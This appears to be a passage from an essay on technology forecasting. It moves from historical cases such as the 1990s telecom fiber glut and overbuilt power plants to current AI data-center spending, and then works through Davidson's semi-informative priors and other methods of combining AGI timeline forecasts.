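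The dates do not fit this story, because highway planning was under way before the fair opened. In 1938 Congress asked the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, to study building six toll roads across the country. The bureau's report, *Toll Roads and Free Roads*, concluded that most could not pay for themselves and proposed about 26,700 miles of free highways instead. President Roosevelt sent it to Congress on 27 April 1939, three days before the fair opened. Pennsylvania had begun building its turnpike by then.

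Where Futurama and the official plan differed, the government followed its own plan. Bel Geddes wanted motorways to stay out of cities, while the bureau wanted them to run into the centers, as many interstates now do. The exhibit's radio controls were never adopted. Futurama may have increased public support for highways, but Congress did not provide most of the money until 1956. At most, the exhibit helped to justify plans that officials had already made.

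Communications satellites depended even less on Arthur C. Clarke's prediction of them. In the October 1945 issue of *Wireless World*, Clarke described three crewed stations that would circle the Earth once a day, so that each stayed above the same spot. Together they could relay broadcasts to almost the whole world. Many communications satellites now use this orbit. But the engineer John Pierce of Bell Labs worked out the technical options and likely value of communications satellites in 1954, and Bell Labs' first active one, Telstar, used a much lower orbit in 1962. Another company's satellite reached a 24-hour orbit in 1963. David Whalen, in a history written for NASA, judged that Clarke's article apparently had little lasting effect.

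Clarke had guessed earlier in 1945 that such a satellite was perhaps half a century away, and it took only eighteen years. It did not need the crews he expected, but his technical idea was right. The builders hardly used his article, so its success is better evidence of foresight than the later success of Moore's law, which thousands of engineers were working to keep true.

### Doubling every 100 days

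In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid vast amounts of optical fiber, encouraged in part by a false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated this figure and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic.

Anything that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year (2^(365 ÷ 100)). Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days produces nearly 2,000-fold growth, compared with 8-fold for doubling each year.

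The claim had once been nearly true. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko (2002) estimates that traffic on the main American networks rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, growing almost tenfold a year. Growth then fell back to about a doubling each year, but people kept repeating the old rate.

They could have caught the mistake with simple arithmetic. Many people said internet traffic was doubling every three months, which means it would grow 16-fold a year and almost 17-million-fold in the six years to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that each of the world's 500 million users would then have averaged about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits a second and were online for less than an hour a day.

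Planners also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the internet used only a tenth of that network at the end of 1997. The first two columns of figures below are from Odlyzko, and the others are calculated from them.

| Service | Share of capacity, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Growth over four years | Size in 2001 (whole network in 1997 = 1) |
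|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 16-fold | 1.6 |
| Private lines and similar data services | 45% | 40% | 3.8-fold | 1.7 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 1.5-fold | 0.7 |
| Total | 100% | | | 4.0 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold. In the same four years, companies increased the length of fiber in the ground fivefold, and engineers learned to send about a hundred times as much data down each fiber by using many colors of light at once. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold. Even that would have been too little if internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, because the internet alone would then have needed about 2,500 times the capacity of the entire 1997 network.

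The statistic was only one cause of the boom. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) says that the boom can be understood only in light of new technology and new regulation, which made forecasts highly uncertain. A 1996 law had opened telephone markets to new competitors, and investors were eager to fund them. Some executives also used the figure to defend what they were already doing. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that the rapid doubling proved that the supply of fiber could not meet demand. *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (Odlyzko, 2010) blames bubbles mainly on gullibility. The false figure probably both led companies to build more and helped some of them justify building they would have done anyway.

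Predictions of huge demand did not lead companies to coordinate their investments. The economist Shane Greenstein, quoted in Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, saw several companies making large investments at once, each expecting huge demand and none taking account of the others. Even a company with the right forecast could fail in such a market. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, recalls that Global Crossing planned its first Atlantic cable on the assumption that demand would double each year. It had not expected so many competitors, inspired by a higher growth forecast, to lay cables too, and it went bankrupt.

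Inflated traffic forecasts were not new. Odlyzko quotes a story about a promoter of a British railway in 1844 who counted the sheep in a Wiltshire town on its fair day. The promoter assumed the same number would need transport every day, doubled or trebled it to allow for growth, and concluded that sheep alone would earn the railway 15 percent.

The forecast could still have fulfilled itself if cheap capacity had made people use far more of it. The telecom analyst Jack Grubman claimed that it did, saying "Capacity actually creates demand in this business". Odlyzko tested the idea on the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity in late 1998, traffic rose only briefly above its trend. SWITCH expanded the link almost fivefold in 2000, again without a lasting effect. Over nearly five years, capacity grew 165 percent a year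 and traffic 88 percent. One academic network is a small sample, but it was severely congested before the 1998 expansion, so any hidden demand should have appeared when capacity grew.

### What became of the fiber

Prices collapsed when the new networks competed for too few customers. A fast connection between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures Gerena cites. The glut was mainly in lines between cities, and many rural areas still had no affordable fast connection.

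It is less certain how much fiber companies had wasted. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* reports that only 2.7 percent of the recently laid fiber was in use by 2002. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, representatives of the fiber maker OFS Fitel called similar figures too pessimistic, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that companies owned from those they had swapped or leased from one another. It finds excessive entry only in the swaps and leases, so counting every company's advertised network would overstate how excessive the physical construction was.

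Accounts also conflict on how much of the fiber was later used. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says that networks eventually used all of it, but Communications of the ACM describes miles of cable that companies left unused while laying more. Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fiber never carried data, because better fiber came on the market. But companies had commonly buried four empty pipes and filled only one, and some later ran the new fiber through the spares. He would like to see real data from even one large company.

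Cheap capacity helped the companies that survived. The economist Randall Morck suggests that manias may partly make up for a chronic lack of investment in innovation, even though the last investors to join earn little. So an overbuilt network can benefit society and still be evidence that its builders forecast demand badly.

### Power plants that nobody needed

A generation earlier, electric utilities made a similar mistake with accurate data. From the end of the Second World War until 1973, American electricity use grew about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. A large power plant took about that long to plan and build, so utilities ordered enough plants to meet twice the current demand. Then oil and electricity prices rose sharply, and over the next ten years electricity use grew by only about a quarter. A utility that had prepared for demand to double had planned about 60 percent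 more capacity than it needed.

Utilities cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors, some already partly built. The Washington Public Power Supply System had tried to build five at once. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

These forecasts caused the building programs, and the cost of building then helped make the forecasts wrong. Utilities passed much of that cost on to their customers, who used less electricity as their bills rose. Regulators usually let utilities earn a return on what they had invested, so managers had a financial reason to believe high forecasts. The wasted investment was harder to recover than it was with fiber, because a spare pipe can hold a better cable later, while a half-built reactor has few other uses.

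### Data centers built on forecasts of AI demand

IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) compares the AI boom with the years from 1998 to 2000, when telecom companies spent over $100 billion on fiber. The AI boom is much larger. The 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, as reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), add up to about $740 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, these companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending. That total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI.

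Expectations of future demand are a direct cause of this construction, since current revenue could not pay for it. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's securities filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future commitments. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue, so the company can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing.

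Demand for AI is better documented than internet traffic was in 1998. Anthropic had to report its quarterly revenue to regulators, and it was about twelve times its level a year earlier. Investors could still mistake a spurt of growth for a permanent rate, as they did with the traffic figures of 1995 and 1996. Anthropic's growth fell from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. In December 2026 Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

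Forecasts of data centers' electricity use raise the same problem that utilities faced in the 1970s. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. It warned that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and that developers will not build them all. Developers often apply to several utilities before choosing a site, so adding up applications can count the same data center several times.

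People have exaggerated computers' electricity use before. During the telecom boom, according to ClickZ, people widely repeated a false claim that the internet used 8 percent of American electricity. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that the true figure was about 1 percent. But the new projections start from much better measurements, and grid operators can already see the demand from AI, so the old error is a reason to check the new projections rather than dismiss them.

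Much of the money is now borrowed. In late November 2026, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The sale then looks like independent demand, although the chipmaker partly paid for it. Investors had already become nervous, and an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

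If demand falls short, less of this investment may survive than survived the telecom bust. AI chips lose much of their value within several years as better ones appear, while buildings, grid connections and cables last longer. The boom is already increasing demand for cables. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* describes an agreement under which Verizon will use existing fiber where possible and build new routes where necessary.

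### When spending keeps a trend going

The growth in the supply of AI chips, like Moore's law, depends on ever more spending, though it can look like a law of progress. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Spending by the four largest buyers rose about 1.8-fold in 2026, and the computing power that a given sum can buy grows about 1.4-fold a year. Multiplying 1.8 by 1.4 gives about 2.5, so more than half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from larger budgets. The match is approximate because the companies also spend on land, buildings and other equipment.

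If spending stopped rising, growth in computing power would slow from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from nine months to about two years. If spending fell by half in a year, the chips sold that year would have 30 percent less total computing power than those sold the year before. Either change could happen without any scientific obstacle. Budgets also cannot keep growing as they have. Another four years of 1.8-fold growth would bring the four companies' spending to about $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current annual US output.

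Fisher and Severini's suspicion that belief in AGI could bring it about is therefore only partly plausible. Belief can lead people to fund chips, researchers and power plants, and it can make suppliers confident enough to prepare for each other's products. But it cannot ensure that more computing power will produce the abilities people hope for, just as the chip industry's roadmap could not make a processor that ran at 29 billion cycles a second possible. If a trend continues while companies spend more, that shows each step so far was technically possible and that somebody thought it worth the price. It is much weaker evidence that later steps will be possible at a price anyone will pay.

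The same reasoning applies if the spending stops. Investors abandoned telecom companies from 2000 onward, but by Odlyzko's estimates American internet traffic still doubled in both 2001 and 2002. A crash in AI investment would slow the growth of computing power and probably the progress that depends on it, but would not by itself show that AI was less useful than its users had found it.

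## How should conflicting precedents be combined into one forecast?

AI resembles several precedents, and each suggests a different forecast. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. An insurer estimating a smoking marathon runner's chance of dying within a year would get one answer from the death rate for runners and another from the death rate for smokers. The class of runners who smoke would fit better, but it may be too small to give a reliable rate. If the insurer keeps adding details, the class shrinks until it contains only the applicant.

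AI is software, a general-purpose technology, a possible cause of faster growth and arguably a new kind of mind. The table shows what each of these classes suggests about whether world economic growth will jump again before 2100.

| Class | Record | Chance of a jump by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | No program has caused a lasting jump in growth | Near zero |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam came with a jump, but electricity and computing did not | Between zero and one in three |
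| Growth transitions | Two jumps while output doubled about 24 times | 21% |
| New kinds of mind | Humans transformed the world, but took about 290,000 years to start farming | High eventually, with no date |

AI belongs to all of these reference classes, so more data on them would not show which one to use. A forecaster has to ask what caused the earlier outcomes and whether the same cause applies to AI. For growth, that mostly means asking whether AI can replace workers.

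### Kokotajlo's complaint about the "outside view"

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should stop using the term because they now apply it to too many different methods. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he has also heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. His lists of what people call the outside view and the inside view both include Cotra's model of when developers could afford to train a transformative AI.

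Kokotajlo mainly worries that people trust weak methods because reference classes have worked. Records of many similar building projects can improve a forecast for the next one. That success does not justify relying on a hunch that AGI sounds too strange, or adding ten years to a forecast because one's friends are probably biased. He asks people to name the method they are using, and to call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy. By that standard, growth transitions and new kinds of mind are only analogies for AI.

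He still likes reference classes, and even a poor base rate is worth having because it gives other people a number to check and dispute. It also reminds forecasters how often similar efforts have failed, which Kahneman's textbook team forgot. If the class is small or fits badly, the forecaster can give it less weight relative to other evidence.

### Estimating AGI dates from the length of the search

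*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) works out what someone could conclude about AGI without knowing anything about AI systems. It imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not yet arrived. It defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

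The simplest method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. If the sun has risen on *N* days out of *N* and we know nothing else, the rule puts the chance that it will rise tomorrow at (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. For AGI, each year is a trial, so after *N* years without AGI, the chance of it arriving the next year is 1 ÷ (*N* + 2). At the end of 2020, after 64 such years, the rule gave about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

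Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. The rule also gives a building that has stood for a month about an even chance of being demolished within the next month, though most buildings last much longer.

He corrects the rule by adding more imaginary failures at the start. If *b* is their number, the chance of success in the first year is 1 ÷ (1 + *b*), and the chance of failure in year *j*, if all earlier years have failed, is (*b* + *j* − 1) ÷ (*b* + *j*). When we multiply these chances over the next *t* years, nearly everything cancels. After *T* years of failure, this leaves

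chance of success in the next t years = t ÷ (T + b + t)

The parameter *b* is the number of years after which someone starting the search would expect a 50 percent chance of having succeeded, so a larger *b* means more initial pessimism. Laplace's rule has a *b* of 1. After looking at four reference classes, Davidson chose 299, which makes the chance of success in the first year 1 in 300.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson thinks it is |
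|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

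For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. His cautious figure allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. He included the third class as a check, since a method that predicted a flood of breakthroughs across all of science would be wrong. He considers all four arguments weak and did not combine them with a formula. His preferred range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

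By 2026 the search had lasted 70 years. The chance of success in the next ten is then

- 10 ÷ (70 + 1 + 10) = 12 percent with *b* = 1
- 10 ÷ (70 + 299 + 10) = 2.6 percent with *b* = 299

The seventy years of failure hardly affect the second figure, which would be 3.2 percent without them. A long record of failure is therefore a poor argument that AGI must be far away. Anyone who gets a very low number from this method must have started out expecting AGI to take centuries.

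People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so a critic could start the count much earlier. But technology advanced slowly for most of history, and when Davidson weighted each year by technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to only 139 modern years. Adding them would lower the estimate from 2.6 percent to 1.9 percent.

### Counting effort or compute instead of years

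Counting years ignores how fast AI research has grown. In a second version of the method, Davidson counts each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as a trial. He assumed that this total grows by 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research in general. A year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years, so 70 years become 174 and the next ten become 25. With *b* = 299, the chance is

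25 ÷ (174 + 299 + 25) = 5 percent

With *b* = 1 it stays at about 12 percent, because the extra past failures cancel out the extra future trials.

The third version counts increases in the compute used for the largest training run. To compare compute with research, Davidson used a result from image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 44, equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute, while total research had roughly doubled. He therefore equated one doubling of research with about five doublings of compute. Research growing at 4.3 percent a year takes 16.5 years to double, so each doubling of compute counts as 3.3 ordinary years.

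If training compute keeps growing about 4.5-fold a year, each calendar year counts as roughly seven ordinary ones. Converting all compute growth since 1956 into ordinary years in the same way gives about a 12 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years, even with *b* = 299. If budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, by 40 percent a year, the chance would be about 3 percent. Both estimates depend on the assumption that compute drives progress.

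Davidson's central estimates in 2021 for AGI by 2036 were 4 percent when he counted past failures by years, 8 percent by research and 15 percent by compute. The compute estimate is higher partly because he gave half the weight to a version that starts counting only once enough compute to match a brain became affordable, which leaves fewer failures. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible. The compute forecasts are now out of date. The cautious forecast was that the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2036, and developers have already spent more than that.

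### Adding evidence from current systems

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, but a forecaster in 2026 has to include it. For example, systems as capable as today's might have a 50% chance of existing by now if AGI is less than ten years away, but only a 10% chance if it is further off. By Bayes' rule, seeing such systems would then multiply the odds of AGI within ten years by five.

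With *b* = 299, the odds rise from 10:369 to 50:369, or a 12 percent chance. With *b* = 1, they rise from 10:71 to 50:71, or 41 percent. The table shows the chance of AGI within ten years under other assumptions.

| Initial pessimism | No evidence from current systems | Evidence 5 times likelier if AGI is near | Evidence 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 12% | 41% | 74% |
| b = 99 | 5.6% | 23% | 54% |
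| b = 299 | 2.6% | 12% | 35% |
| b = 999 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 16% |

*b* matters most when the forecast uses no current evidence. Lowering *b* from 299 to 1 raises the odds 5.2-fold, about as much as evidence that is five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. But the strength of the evidence is harder to estimate than *b*. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work might say that today's systems are only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is near. Someone who thinks AI is starting to automate AI research might say 20 times. In 2026, that judgment affects the forecast more than any choice within Davidson's range for *b*, and there is no past case of AGI to check it against.

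Evidence from current systems can also lower a forecast. In 2021 Davidson calculated that someone who ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, based on the systems of the time, should lower their probability of AGI by 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent.

### Counting the same trend twice

Forecasters can easily count the same AI progress several times. METR's time horizons, benchmark records and the earlier dates that experts now give for AGI largely reflect the same improvement in language models. Suppose each is five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. A forecaster who treats them as independent would then multiply the odds that AGI is near by 125. With *b* = 299, this raises the chance from 2.6 to 77 percent. If all three carry exactly the same information, the chance should rise only to 12 percent.

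To avoid this double counting, a forecaster can ask how likely each new fact was, given the facts already counted. Once we know how much time horizons have grown, we would expect new benchmark records whether or not AGI is near. The records might be 90 percent likely if AGI is near and 75 percent likely if it isn't, a ratio of 1.2. Together, the two facts then raise the odds that AGI is near sixfold instead of 25-fold, which gives a 14 percent chance.

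Forecasters should also avoid double-counting evidence already used in the starting estimate. If they counted trials in compute, that estimate already reflects the growth of training runs, so they should give less than full weight to progress that was predictable from that growth.

### Averages, models and scenarios

Averaging forecasts often works well. In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and found that equal weights are hard to beat, even with methods that should do better in theory. In the M4 competition, which compared forecasting methods on many series of data, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data. One possible explanation, mentioned in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023),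 is that forecasters have to estimate better weights from limited data, which introduces errors.

This research gives weaker support for averaging precedents for AGI because it mostly covers quantities that people can measure repeatedly. Wang and colleagues also note that combining forecasts helps little when they all rely on the same information. An equally weighted average also depends on how we divide the classes. Suppose software and general-purpose technologies each suggest a 0 percent chance of some outcome, growth transitions suggest 20 percent, and new kinds of mind suggest 40 percent. The average is 15 percent, but merging the first two classes raises it to 20 percent without any new evidence.

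A model's weight should also fall when its predictions fail. Someone who in 1956 thought *b* = 1 and *b* = 299 equally likely would get 7.5 percent by averaging the two current forecasts. But *b* = 1 implied only a 1 in 71 chance of going 70 years without AGI, compared with 81 percent for *b* = 299. Updating on those 70 years cuts the weight on *b* = 1 from 50 percent to under 2 percent and lowers the combined forecast to 2.8 percent, before adding evidence from current systems. Davidson applied this correction to his own mix of models, in which he had also put 10 percent on AGI being impossible.

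Researchers at Epoch AI combined very different kinds of models. In *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), they rated Davidson's the best outside-view model and Cotra's the most compelling inside-view model. They weighted the models by how likely each team member thought each model's assumptions were to be roughly right. They separately averaged forecasts based on people's judgment, since these are closer to final opinions than to starting points. Even so, a commenter on the review found it hard to tell how independent the approaches were, because a crowd forecast may already take the models into account.

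Kokotajlo is skeptical of mixing methods with weights chosen by intuition. He points out that this is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of forecasting tournaments. But explicit weights at least let readers see where they disagree and substitute their own.

The type of average can matter as much as the weights. David Atkinson recombined one set of AGI forecasts using the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. The results were 28 percent by 2030, 59 percent by 2050 and 89 percent by 2100, close to those from the original method. When forecasts disagree more, the ordinary and geometric averages can differ widely. For forecasts of 1 and 50 percent, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent and the geometric version is 9 percent. The ordinary average is correct if one of two models is right and we think each is equally likely to be.

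Scenarios such as *AI 2027* combine precedents into a story, and their detail makes them persuasive. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

Scenarios are more useful when they divide the future into branches with a probability for each. With *b* = 299, and before adding evidence from current systems, the compute method gave about 12 percent if training compute keeps growing at its recent pace and 3 percent if budgets stop growing. Someone who thinks these branches are equally likely should forecast 7 or 8 percent and revise that as spending figures come in.

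### Why the definition of AGI matters

The formula counts 70 failures, which makes sense only if people agree that no year so far has been a success. OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era in 2026. If it was right, the search is over and the formula no longer applies. If AGI arrives gradually, there may never be a single year that counts as the success. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's method, also objected that there was no clear-cut first trial and called the method useless. That goes too far, because the method shows that a long unsuccessful search proves little, but its percentages are meaningful only if people can recognise the outcome.

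Davidson admits that his choice of *b* may not respond to small changes in the definition of the AI being forecast. With *b* = 299, the formula gives 2.6 percent both for AI that can do every cognitive task and for AI that can also do every physical job, although the second achievement includes the first and so cannot be more likely. The strength of current evidence also depends on the definition. A record score in mathematics is stronger evidence about when AI will prove theorems than about when it will run a company.

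Some people define AGI as a list of abilities. Language models improved at writing, programming and mathematics together, so treating such abilities as independent makes AGI look too unlikely. Davidson calculated that if three independent abilities were still missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20 percent chance of being achieved by 2036, the chance of achieving all three by then was 0.8 percent.

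Averaging is also misleading when the forecasts are of different events. Davidson forecast AGI and Cotra forecast transformative AI. These could arrive years apart, so an average of the two dates is not a forecast of either.
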